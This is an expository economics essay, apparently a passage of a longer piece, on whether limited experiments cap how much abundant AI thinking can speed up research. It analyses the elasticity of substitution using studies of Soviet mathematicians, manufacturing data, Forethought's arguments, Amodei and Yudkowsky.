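The changes in these studies are tiny compared with those in the argument about AI. The Soviet émigrés added 1.5 percent to the number of American mathematicians who had been active in the late 1980s, or 2.7 percent weighted by citations. They came to write about 12 percent of the papers in the ten most Soviet specialties. The largest influx relative to a country's existing mathematicians was 12 percent by headcount, in Israel, and 16.6 percent weighted by citations, in Sweden. With equal cost shares and fixed experiment input, a 16.6 percent increase in thinking raises output by 7.7 percent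 if σ is 0.5 and by 8.1 percent if σ is 2. A hundredfold increase, as in the earlier examples, would double output if σ is 0.5 and multiply it by about 30 if σ is 2.

We can estimate how large an influx would be needed to distinguish those two values. In the American data for 1992 to 1999, the standard error of predicted output was about 2 percent. With equal cost shares again, the amount of thinking would have to rise by about half, with everything else fixed, for the two predictions to differ by twice that error. American mathematics would have needed nearly 15,000 additional mathematicians, all with posts and as productive as those already there. The actual influx was 336 mathematicians, who competed for existing posts.

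## From one field to the whole of research

Mathematics needs hardly any equipment, so if thinking becomes cheap, a society can make more discoveries by shifting effort from laboratory work to mathematics. That shift raises the overall ratio of thinking to experiments even if no project replaces any experiments with thought. The elasticity of substitution, σ, can therefore be higher for research as a whole than for any single field or project.

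### Fixed recipes that add up to a flexible whole

The economist Hendrik Houthakker worked out an extreme case in 1955, summarized in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones 2004). In his model, every firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so σ is 0 within each firm, but the proportions differ between firms. Each firm has limited capacity, so the economy can expand only by bringing in less efficient firms. Houthakker showed that if the firms' input needs follow a Pareto distribution, a lopsided pattern also found among high incomes, the economy as a whole has a Cobb-Douglas production function, with a σ of 1.

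The same thing can happen with research projects. Suppose a result is worth 100,000 dollars to a funder, and a unit of thinking and a unit of experiment each cost 10,000 dollars. One project needs 2 units of thinking and 6 of experiment. It costs 80,000 dollars, so the funder pays for it. Another needs 12 units of thinking and 2 of experiment. It costs 140,000 dollars, so the funder rejects it. If the price of thinking halves, the two projects cost 70,000 and 80,000 dollars, and the funder pays for both. The ratio of thinking to experiment across funded projects rises from 0.33 to 1.75, although each project still needs the same amount of both.

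If research as a whole is Cobb-Douglas, more thinking can raise output without limit even when the amount of experiment is fixed. That requires an endless supply of projects that need less and less experiment per result. If every result instead took at least a tenth of the experiment input that an average result takes today, existing laboratories could never support more than ten times today's output, however much thinking was available. Houthakker showed that rigid projects can add up to a flexible whole, but not that they do so in research.

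Jones extends the idea to a single producer who can choose among many known methods. In a simulation with about 500 methods, each with a σ of 0.5, he calculated the most the producer could make with each mix of capital and labor. On average, the results matched a Cobb-Douglas function. One percent more capital per worker raised output per worker by 0.325 percent, close to the one third his theory predicts. A biologist with plenty of thinking and few samples might similarly switch to a method that uses more thinking and fewer samples.

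This version also depends on a Pareto distribution, this time of the methods' productivity. Jones cites evidence that the value of patents and the number of papers per scientist follow such a distribution, though for patents it is hard to distinguish from similar ones. But neither measures how little experiment a discovery can require, which is what matters here.

### Substitution in American factories

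Houthakker's conclusion depends on the distribution he assumed, so Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, measured it instead. They used American manufacturing censuses, each covering more than 180,000 plants.

When wages rise, a plant can replace some of its workers with machines. Plants that already rely on machines also see their costs rise less than their competitors' costs, so they can charge less and win customers. That shift raises the whole sector's ratio of capital to labor even if no plant changes how it works. Oberfield and Raval combine the two effects in one formula:

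$$\sigma_{\text{agg}} = (1-\chi)\,\sigma + \chi\,\varepsilon$$

Here σ measures substitution within plants, and ε (epsilon) measures how readily buyers switch between plants' products when relative prices change. The weight χ (chi) depends on how much plants differ:

$$\chi = \frac{\sum_i \theta_i(\alpha_i-\alpha)^2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

In this expression, α is capital's share of total spending on capital and labor, $\alpha_i$ is the same share for plant *i*, and $\theta_i$ is that plant's share of total spending. If all plants have the same capital share, χ is 0 and buyers' choices make no difference. If every plant uses only capital or only labor, χ is 1 and all substitution comes from buyers.

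| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| σ within a plant | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| χ among plants in the same industry | about 0.1 |
| χ among industries | 0.07 |
| ε between plants in the same industry | 3 to 7 in 1987 |
| ε between industries | about 1 |
| σ for manufacturing as a whole | 0.72 in 1987, 0.54 in 2007 |

Plants also buy materials, which make up about half of their costs, so a change in wages moves fewer customers than an ε of 3 to 7 would imply. After adjusting for this, the effective ε within industries averaged 2.9 in 1987. With an average σ of 0.43 within plants, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or about 0.68 for a typical industry.

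Buyers switch readily between similar products, but this accounts for only about a third of all substitution in manufacturing, because plants in the same industry use fairly similar mixes of capital and labor. For χ to reach even 0.2, the spread in plants' ratios of capital costs to labor costs would have to be more than three times as wide as it is.

Epoch AI took its σ of 0.7 from the 2014 version of this work. The published version gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7, with a slight decline since 1970. Once they allow for plants opening and closing, Oberfield and Raval treat their main estimates as upper bounds and put the true value between 0.35 and 0.65 on average. With equal cost shares, research can reach at most 5 times today's speed if σ is 0.7, 2.3 times if it is 0.54, and 1.5 times if it is 0.35. The manufacturing estimates therefore suggest a tighter bottleneck than Epoch AI expected.

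The borrowed figure also describes a whole sector, so it already includes substitution by buyers. A laboratory with a single line of research resembles a plant, for which σ is 0.3 to 0.5. An AI company with several lines is somewhere between a plant and a sector.

### Two fields with different needs

Research probably varies more than manufacturing, since it includes both mathematics and clinical trials. Suppose, for example, that two fields receive equal funding. Experiments account for 0.8 of costs in a laboratory field and 0.2 in a theoretical field, and σ is 0.5 within each. Experiments' overall share is then 0.5, and each field differs from it by 0.3, so χ is 0.3²/(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.36.

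If users readily swap one field's results for the other's, with an ε of 2, the σ for both fields together is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 2 = 1.04. If they do not, and ε is 0.5, the overall σ stays at 0.5. (The formula for plants requires an ε above 1, because a seller facing less responsive buyers would always gain by raising its price. Oberfield and Raval's version for whole industries doesn't need this condition, and it is the better model for fields.)

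A funding agency that gives each field a fixed share of its budget regardless of prices falls between these two cases. Here ε is 1 and the overall σ is 0.68.

An overall σ of 1.04 describes only small changes from today's mix, so it does not mean the ceiling is gone. Oberfield and Raval define their own measure in the same way. As thinking becomes cheaper, both fields come to spend most of their money on experiments. Their cost shares become more alike, so χ shrinks and the overall σ falls back toward 0.5. When the price of thinking has fallen 100-fold, χ is 0.03 and the overall σ is 0.55.

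The table shows what happens if total experiment input is fixed but can move between the fields. Outputs are multiples of today's.

| | Results hard to swap (ε = 0.5) | Results easy to swap (ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall σ today | 0.5 | 1.04 |
| Total output with 100 times the thinking | 1.98 | 5.8 |
| Laboratory field's output | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| Theoretical field's output | 4.8 | 20 |
| Limit on total output with unlimited thinking | 2 | 6.6 |

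Reallocation triples the ceiling in this example but doesn't remove it. Someone who put an elasticity of 1.04 into a CES function would predict no limit and an 11-fold gain from 100 times the thinking, about twice the correct figure.

Much of the gain comes from moving experiment input into the theoretical field, where a small amount raises output a lot. AI researchers can do this easily because the same chips can run almost any trial, but a telescope is of no use to a biologist who needs an incubator. If all equipment had to stay in its present field, the limit with an ε of 2 would be 2.8 instead of 6.6. Over a decade or more, funders could avoid this restriction by replacing worn-out equipment with different kinds.

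The gain also depends on how much fields differ in practice. In the spending data for American universities mentioned earlier, equipment and software made up about 4 percent of direct research costs overall and 15 percent in physics. Two equally funded fields with those shares would have a χ of only 0.035, and with an ε of 2 the overall σ would rise from 0.5 to 0.55. These figures leave out supplies and companies' drug trials, so the spread across all research must be wider, but it would have to be much wider for χ to reach the 0.36 in the example.

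### When one route is enough

Both fields in the two-field example have ceilings, but the theoretical field could be replaced with one that needs no experiments and can grow without limit. If ε is 0.5 and the laboratory field keeps its equipment, total output could then reach only 2.5 times its present level, because users would still need the laboratory field's results. If ε is 1 or more, total output would have no limit.

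The same logic underlies Forethought's argument, mentioned earlier, that only one route to much more capable AI has to avoid the computing bottleneck. Forethought calls this a "strongest link" view, in contrast to the "weakest link" view built into a CES function with σ below 1. The possible routes include:

- learning from small experiments and extrapolating to large models
- designing much better experiments
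- improving the software built around a model, known as scaffolding
- creating a cycle in which AI systems help to produce better data for training their successors

In Oberfield and Raval's terms, ε is very high because every route leads to the same result and nobody minds which one a company takes. The logic is sound but limited. A σ estimated from the methods laboratories use today could miss a method that becomes attractive only when thinking is very cheap.

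How soon such a route would help depends on how far behind it is now. Suppose the current route has a σ of 0.5 and equal cost shares, so more thinking can at most double its speed. An alternative has a σ of 1 and the same cost shares but, with today's inputs, makes only a tenth as much progress. Used alone, it overtakes the current route once thinking has increased about 400-fold. If it starts at a hundredth of the current route's speed, the required increase is about 40,000-fold. Until then, the bottleneck on the current route largely determines the pace.

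The routes may also share an obstacle. If four independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of avoiding the bottleneck, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59 percent. But if every route's ideas have to be tested in near-frontier experiments, all four may fail together, and having four adds little. Forethought introduces each route with a "maybe", so its list gives reason to doubt a confident forecast of a low ceiling but is not evidence that a way around it exists.

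### A proof does not replace a vaccine

The value of moving between fields depends on what people want from research. Someone who needs a malaria vaccine can't use a theorem instead, so for that purpose ε between mathematics and vaccine research is practically zero. The only useful substitutes are other ways of developing the vaccine, and all of them end with the same slow experiment if regulators require a trial in people.

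Reallocation can even delay a particular goal. In the example with an ε of 2, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises total output 5.8-fold but cuts the laboratory field's output by 87 percent, because its experiment input moves to the theoretical field. Users as a group are better off because they readily accept the theoretical field's results instead, but a patient waiting for a drug from the laboratory field is worse off. Funders could prevent the drop by protecting the laboratory field's equipment, but even then its output would rise by at most 25 percent.

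Forecasts of general scientific progress can therefore assume a higher σ than forecasts of a cure for a particular disease. AI capability is closer to the general case, because a company that wants a more useful model usually doesn't much care whether the gain came from better data or a better training method. So the strongest-link argument is more persuasive for AI research than for medicine.

Even for general progress, counting discoveries would exaggerate the gain. In the same example, the number of results from the two fields rises about tenfold, while their combined value to users rises 5.8-fold. Results in the theoretical field have become so plentiful that one more is worth only about a twelfth as much as before, relative to a laboratory result.

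## Extrapolating far beyond the observed range

In the two-field example, the overall elasticity fell from 1.04 to 0.55 as thinking became 100 times cheaper. Any measured σ could shift in the same way when forecasters apply it to changes in the mix of inputs far larger than the modest ones economists measured it from. Forethought points out that studies often cover only a twofold range in the ratio of labor to capital, and calls extrapolating from that to several orders of magnitude "truly heroic".

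The table shows research output when experiment input stays fixed and cost shares start equal.

| Increase in thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

Suppose a study finds that doubling the thinking in some laboratories multiplied their output by 1.38, give or take 0.05. That would be unusually precise for a measurement of research output, yet any σ from 0.5 to 1.2 would fit it. Across that range of σ, the predicted output after a thousandfold increase in thinking runs from 2 to 81 times the original.

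Forecasts often assume a value for σ, the elasticity of substitution, rather than estimating it from data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models physical research by combining cognitive labor with physical labor and capital in a Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes that σ is 1. It gives cognitive labor a weight of 0.7 because labor accounts for about 70 percent of American research spending. A thousandfold increase in cognitive labor then multiplies research effort by 126. With the same weight and a σ of 0.5, it would multiply research effort by 3.3.

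### When σ changes with the mix

Any estimate of σ applies near the mix of inputs where it was measured, and using the CES function means assuming that σ is the same for every other mix. Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow introduced the function in 1961. Growiec and Muck describe it as probably the most popular one that lets income shares change, but its popularity isn't evidence that σ is constant in real laboratories.

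There is reason to expect σ to fall as thinking becomes plentiful. The first extra hours of planning might save a lot of bench time by eliminating duplicate experiments and badly chosen controls. Once every experiment is well chosen, further planning saves little. But σ could also rise. A few extra analysts may not help a laboratory, while a thousand could build a simulation that replaces a whole class of tests.

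Suppose σ has one value until thinking has increased tenfold and another value after that, with equal cost shares at the start.

| σ up to 10-fold | σ beyond 10-fold | Output at 10-fold | Output at 1,000-fold | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

An economist with perfect data up to a tenfold increase could not tell the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. Whether a ceiling exists depends entirely on σ at extreme mixes, where there are no data.

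Tadepalli's model of AI research contains a sharp change of this kind, although it concerns human and AI labor, which are both forms of thinking. If AI can do half of the research tasks, the two are perfect substitutes until there is as much AI labor as human labor, after which σ is 0.61. Someone who studied only the first range would conclude that adding AI labor raises output without limit, but in the model output can never exceed 5.9 times what the people produce alone.

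Some evidence suggests that σ changes in ordinary production. *Empirical Essays on the Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Change, and Economic Growth* (2003) estimates σ for Japan, Britain and the United States over roughly a century each and finds that it varied over time. However, such long series have the identification problem described earlier, so part of the estimated variation may be biased technical change.

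For AI research, Whitfill has suggested that an intelligence explosion might start and then fizzle out if σ falls below 1. Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts", which happen when AI improves only some of the algorithms involved. If two processes each account for half of a model's compute, a tenfold improvement in one makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, but another tenfold improvement in the same process adds only 9 percent. Some algorithms also have a natural limit; for example, a program that runs at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

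In a July 2026 research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Whitfill and Cunningham list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including a shortage of experiments. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### New methods for a new mix

σ might also rise with time. In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, Jones (2003) begins by noting that most estimates of σ between capital and labor are below 1. Yet American income per person had grown at a steady rate for about 125 years, while equipment kept getting cheaper relative to other goods. According to a standard theorem, that combination requires σ to be 1, unless technical progress makes only labor more efficient.

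His solution is that σ is below 1 in the short run and equal to 1 in the long run. Every production method suits a particular mix of inputs and works poorly with a very different one. Given time, people invent methods for the new mix. Applied to research, and leaving out a term for general productivity, his function is

$$Y = \left(a\left(\frac{T}{T^*}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\left(\frac{E}{E^*}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} (T^*)^{a}(E^*)^{1-a}$$

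where T* and E* are the amounts of thinking and experiment that suit the current methods. If a laboratory uses exactly those amounts, the large bracket equals 1 and output follows the Cobb-Douglas function. With any other mix, output is lower.

Suppose thinking increases 100-fold, σ is 0.5 in the short run and the weights are equal. Output rises to 1.98 times its original level with the old methods, 5.7 times with methods suited to a tenfold increase in thinking, and 10 times with methods suited to the full increase.

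In the 2004 paper discussed in the previous section, Jones distinguishes local and global production functions rather than the short and long run. The local function gives the output of a single method, and the global function gives the best output from all known methods. The difference matters for timing because a laboratory can switch to a known method fairly soon, but someone has to invent an unknown one first.

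The global function also has a limit. If σ is below 1 within every method, every method has a ceiling, and so does any finite collection of them. Output can stay on the Cobb-Douglas path only if new methods keep arriving. Jones's simulation with about 500 methods could not show this limit because he tried only input mixes within the range that those methods covered.

Methods for extreme mixes may also be hard to find. With the numbers in Jones's simulations, methods that suit ten times as much capital per worker are 100,000 times as rare. He chose those numbers for illustration. He says studies of patents and scientific productivity typically give lower values, which would make such methods only 3 to 32 times as rare.

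Adaptation also need not raise σ all the way to 1. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2015), in *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share*, let firms choose between methods that use labor efficiently and methods that use capital efficiently. Changing methods is costly, which keeps σ low at first. The long-run σ depends on how the two kinds of efficiency trade off, and it equals 1 only for one specific form of that trade-off. If adaptation raised σ from 0.5 to 0.8, it would help a great deal but would not remove the bottleneck. A thousandfold increase in thinking would multiply output by 8.3, and no amount of thinking could multiply it by more than 16.

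### How fast could research reorganize itself?

In Jones's account, the long run may take decades to arrive. Forethought argues that AI systems that think very fast could reorganize AI research in days or weeks. Observers might then never notice a period of low σ.

The argument works if reorganizing research takes only thinking. But a new research method is a discovery, and researchers usually have to test it. Before a cell biologist can replace animal tests with a computer model, somebody has to compare the model's predictions with results from real animals. An AI laboratory that wants to rely on small trial runs needs some large runs to check that the small ones predict their results.

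The short-run ceiling therefore applies to the reorganization too. Suppose the reorganization would take ten years at today's pace, and σ is 0.5. Unlimited thinking can shorten this only to five years if experiments make up half the cost of developing the new methods, but to about five weeks if they make up 1 percent. Forethought's "days or weeks" is thus possible where new methods consist mostly of software and planning, but much less plausible where each new method needs its own round of slow physical tests.

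### Reasoning backwards from the ceiling

Davidson's main argument in the Forethought note uses a thought experiment instead of measurement. He asks how fast AI software could improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today and computing power stayed fixed. With equal weights on researchers and computing, the published elasticities mentioned earlier imply a maximum speed between about 2 and 100 times today's.

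He finds a maximum below 10 implausible, which rules out a σ below 0.77 (ρ below −0.3). He also has some doubts about a maximum below 30, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.83 (ρ of −0.2). He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because abundant thinking could help in many ways, such as improving every layer of the software, inventing better algorithms, learning from smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. He notes that a washing machine factory has no clear equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

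This is a legitimate way to test a formula, because if a σ of 0.5 implies something absurd, we should doubt either the value or the formula. But the conclusion about σ is only as reliable as the judgment about the maximum speed, and nobody has seen research with unlimited thinking. The σ implied by a given maximum speed also depends on experiments' share of costs. A maximum speed of at least 10 requires a σ of at least 0.5 if experiments account for a tenth of costs, 0.77 if they account for half, and 0.96 if they account for nine tenths.

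A list of possible savings can also mislead, because the savings overlap. Suppose nine out of ten trials fail, and researchers learn to stop each failure a fifth of the way through. Ten trials then use as much computing as 2.8 full trials, a 3.6-fold saving. If better planning has already reduced the failures to five in ten, early stopping gives only a 1.7-fold saving. Multiplying separate estimates for planning and early stopping would exaggerate their combined effect.

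Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling on the pace of progress. The skeptic would have to believe that, with today's chips, no amount of intelligence could make AI software improve more than, say, five times as fast. That is a strong claim about a field in which researchers can redesign nearly everything about an experiment. A fivefold limit would be plausible for a vaccine that needs years of follow-up in volunteers.

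### What AI research has already been through

Commenters on Davidson's note made a more empirical argument against low values of σ. One estimated that computing for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labor had grown by three or perhaps four. Computing per unit of labor would then have risen at least 10,000-fold, far more than it does in most studies of σ.

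If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs mattered equally today, thinking would have had a weight of only 0.01 percent at the start of that period, and doubling the number of researchers would have achieved practically nothing. If the inputs had instead mattered equally at the start, extra computing would add almost nothing now, and companies would hardly be spending so much on it. A σ of 0.83 fits the history much better, since it gives thinking an initial weight of 14 percent.

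This evidence is especially relevant because abundant AI thinking would move the ratio back toward its earlier level. With computing fixed, thinking could grow 10,000-fold before the ratio returned to where it was 13 years earlier, when researchers were making progress.

But the history is inconclusive. Better software tools now let one researcher manage many more trials, so the labor estimate understates the growth in effective thinking. Davidson accepted the argument against a low σ between thinking and raw computing, but considered it weaker if the experiment input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown by orders of magnitude. He guessed that effective labor had grown perhaps tenfold relative to that number. With a σ of 0.71, such a change would reduce thinking's weight from 50 to 28 percent, so additional thinking would still speed up progress, but by less than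 before.

### Simulating an experiment by thought

Forethought's thought experiment, in which AI systems do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, shows that computational experiments put no ceiling on research progress in the absolute limit.

It doesn't show anything about realistic amounts of thinking, as Forethought recognizes. Suppose an AI system uses 100 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word, and needs ten words to multiply two numbers. Multiplying by thought takes a trillion times as much computing as having the chip do it directly. With a σ of 0.5 and equal cost shares, thinking would have to increase a trillion-fold before this method raised the ceiling from 2 to 4. During a software intelligence explosion, the AI systems would also run on a fixed stock of chips, so a laboratory would do better to run the experiment directly on some of those chips.

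Some physical experiments resemble the computational case. Physicists know the equations that govern the electrons in a molecule, so a long enough calculation could in principle replace some measurements of its properties. A drug's effect on a patient is different, because it also depends on details of the body that nobody has measured.

Thought alone cannot answer a question that existing knowledge leaves open. Suppose two theories fit every observation so far but predict different results for a new experiment. A reasoner has the same evidence whichever theory is true, so reasoning for longer cannot reveal which one it is, and someone has to do the experiment. Each instrument reading can rule out only some of the possibilities, so a fixed set of instruments can settle only a limited number of such questions per year, even if σ is above 1 at today's mix.

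## Whether more intelligent thinking needs fewer experiments

Researchers can answer more questions with the same instruments if they make better choices about what to measure. A good scientist may learn from one experiment what a poor one learns from ten. People who expect superintelligent AI to escape the experimental bottleneck often rely on this difference in the quality of thinking, which forecasts leave out if they count only the amount.

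### Three things intelligence could do

Someone who claims that intelligence overcomes the bottleneck may mean any of the following:

- An intelligent AI does the work of many ordinary thinkers.
- It learns more from each experiment.
- It finds a different way of doing research, which changes σ or the experiment share.

These have very different effects in the CES function. Let $B_T$ and $B_E$ again be the efficiencies of a unit of thinking and a unit of experiment input. When σ is below 1 and thinking grows without limit, research output approaches

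$$(1-a)^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}\,B_E\,E$$

The ceiling does not depend on the efficiency of thinking, $B_T$, so an AI equivalent to a thousand ordinary thinkers brings research to its ceiling sooner without raising it. Learning more from each experiment raises $B_E$, and the ceiling rises in proportion. A different way of doing research changes the factor at the front of the formula. The table starts from equal cost shares and a σ of 0.5.

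| Change | Output with 100 times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 2 |
| Each thinker does the work of ten | 2.00 | 2 |
| Each experiment does the work of three | 5.8 | 6 |
| σ rises to 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Weight of experiments falls to 0.25 | 3.9 | 4 |

Forethought concludes that σ is higher for AI research than published estimates suggest, because those estimates do not reflect workers becoming smarter or faster. But a higher σ is only one way to represent smarter researchers. Faster thinking, for example, is simply more thinking. The choice affects how much output is forecast to rise when thinking goes from 100 to 10,000 times its starting level. The increase is only 3 percent if each experiment does the work of three, but about 30 percent if σ has risen to 0.7 instead.

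### Finding one fault among 1,000

Suppose exactly one of a machine's 1,000 parts is faulty, and nobody has reason to suspect one part more than another. An engineer who tests them one at a time needs about 500 tests on average. If a single test can check any group of parts, she can test half of them, then half of whichever group contains the fault, and so on. Ten tests are always enough, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities.

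The best possible strategy averages 9.98 tests, however intelligent she is. An uneven split sometimes narrows the search faster than an even one, but it takes more tests on average. If she starts by testing 100 of the 1,000 parts, she has a 10 percent chance of narrowing the search to 100 and a 90 percent chance of still having 900 left.

She can do better only if she knows something in advance. Suppose repair records show that 90% of faults are in one of ten particular parts. If she tests those ten together first and then halves, she needs about five tests on average. But the records came from earlier tests, so part of the saving comes from experiments somebody has already done.

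Going from 500 tests to 10 makes each test 50 times as useful, which raises the ceiling 50-fold, but this gain can be made only once. If engineers already need only 15 tests, perfect reasoning would cut that to 10, saving a third. The savings from greater intelligence therefore depend on how wasteful present methods are.

The saving also depends on what a test can do. If the engineer has to remove and inspect each part separately, halving is impossible and no one can do better than 500 tests. A chemist can sometimes test several compounds in one sample, but they may react with each other. With a meter that shows which tenth of the connected parts contains the fault, the engineer would find it in three readings. Inventing such a meter takes thinking, so intelligence can also increase how much an experiment reveals.

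Good design can shorten the wait as well. The engineer could number the parts in binary and have each of the ten tests check all the parts whose numbers have a 1 in a different position. The ten results then give the binary digits of the faulty part's number. Because no test depends on the result of another, she can run all ten at once. If each test takes three weeks, she waits three weeks instead of thirty.

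### The case for large gains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks people use their observations extremely wastefully. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit of information per second. The humans in the story, whose average IQ is 140, receive about 4.2 million bits over a month and a half, then spend years analyzing them. They come to suspect that the message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Further pictures, which arrive ten years apart, let them work out some of that world's physics.

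Yudkowsky then claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. He accepts the limit from the fault-finding example, that nobody can expect one bit of data to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but argues that this limit is far above anything people achieve. The arithmetic supports him, since even 300 bits could distinguish more possibilities than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the author of a story decides what its data contain, so the story cannot show how much scientists have missed in real data.

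In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was sixfold.

That answer would be hard to explain if better researchers were only equivalent to more researchers. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, extra thinking can at most double the speed of research. With a σ of 0.83, each top researcher would have to do the work of about 100 median ones to make progress six times as fast. The answer is easier to believe if top researchers also run better experiments. If they got six times as much out of both their time and their computing, progress would be six times as fast at any σ.

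But eight guesses about a hypothetical laboratory are weak evidence. The best employees may also have done well partly because they got more computing than their colleagues, an advantage that not everyone can have at once.

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), makes a similar argument about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or a new kind of microscopy, arguably drives more than half of the field's progress. With many more talented researchers, he thinks, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He gives several reasons:

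- The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than random search.
- Many of them could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes in general.
- Successful projects often had little money behind them.
- Most of the discoveries do not depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once.

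These are reasonable signs that good ideas were scarce. But success also brings money and equipment, which help the same people succeed again. CRISPR looks obvious in hindsight partly because most people have forgotten the other odd findings from the 1980s that led to no important discovery.

Most of the discoveries Amodei lists are tools, and better tools raise the ceiling on progress because everyone who uses them learns more from each experiment. The overall speedup still depends on the rest of biology. Suppose these discoveries account for half of progress, they come ten times as fast, and nothing else speeds up. Progress is then 5.5 times as fast if the two halves add up, but only 1.8 times as fast if they are successive steps, as in Amdahl's law. Amodei believes most other progress follows from the major discoveries, which would make the gain larger.

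### What intelligence cannot supply

In the same essay, Amodei asks what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. He lists five factors, which limit research in different ways.

| Factor | Example from Amodei | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | How many successive experiments fit into a year |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but few accelerator results to choose between them | How many theories researchers can rule out |
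| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic | How far prediction can replace observation |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | How few experiments are enough |
| Physical laws | Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy | How far equipment can improve |

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example through laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals. He considers only some limits, such as physical laws, to be absolute.

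Noise makes every experiment less informative. Suppose each of the engineer's tests independently gives the wrong answer with probability *p*. To find the fault with near certainty, she then needs on average at least about

$$\frac{\log_2 1000}{1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)}$$

tests. If one answer in ten is wrong, that is 19 tests instead of 10. If four in ten are wrong, it is about 340. Clever analysis can approach these minimums but cannot go below them.

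Researchers can also reduce the noise, as the protein project's team did by fixing its stock solutions. The number of copies of a recipe needed for a given precision rises with the square of the variation between copies. On one plate, that variation fell from 40 to 17 percent, so the team could get the same precision with about a fifth as many copies.

Missing facts are a harder problem than noise. Amodei recalls that the protein measurements he collected as a biologist did not show which types of cell the proteins came from, where in the cell they were, or at what stage of the cell's life. Analysis cannot recover such facts unless they left some trace in the data. Yudkowsky concedes this, writing that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it is not correlated with.

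*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, applies the same reasoning to the falling apple. In a webcam video, two apples falling side by side show no sign of attracting each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their gravity moves each one by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, far less than a faint breeze would. (The physicist's figure is a tenth of that because he forgot to divide the force by the mass.) More video adds little, since frame 21 mostly repeats what the first 20 showed. To measure this force, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specialized balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

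The physicist attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky wrote that the superintelligence would be considering relativity, perhaps ranked behind Newton's theory, not that it would have established it. One commenter adds that relativity may not be more complicated than Newton's theory to a mind with much better mathematics. So a superintelligence might think of the right theory with very little data and still need something like Cavendish's apparatus to confirm it.

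### Quality and quantity of thinking in models

Many models of AI research convert quality into quantity. Cunningham and colleagues suggest counting effective AI researchers as

$$N = K\,C^{\gamma}$$

where K is the computing that runs the AI researchers, C is their capability, and the exponent γ (gamma) measures how much capability is worth compared with numbers. They base C on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI model's scores on many benchmarks, and put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. One more point on the index is then worth 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers, and ten points are worth between 4.5 and 20 times as many.

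The range is wide, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that it is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and models. The formula also treats a more capable AI only as extra thinkers, so when σ is below 1, no value of γ can raise the ceiling.

Tadepalli objects to any conversion of researcher quality into an equivalent number of researchers. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, so in his own model he separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing).

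In his model, running more copies of an AI cannot make up for tasks it is unable to do, and being able to do more tasks cannot make up for a lack of computing, because the same labor is divided among more tasks. For example, if AI supplies as much labor as the human staff, research output reaches twice the human level once AI can do half of the tasks, and does not rise further if AI can do the rest.

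Tadepalli's model does not include experiments, but his objection is even stronger when few ideas can be tested. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 trials a year, and one in five of an outstanding researcher's ideas works, compared with one in a hundred of a novice's. The outstanding researcher gets 20 successes a year. The novices get one, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand, unless they can tell which of their ideas are good without testing them. Where checking takes very little time or money, as when a computer verifies a mathematical proof, enough novices might match the outstanding researcher.

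*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 forecast, separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Better coding helps an AI laboratory run experiments faster, but it matters less and less as computing power for experiments runs short. Better taste keeps helping because the laboratory gets more value from each experiment.

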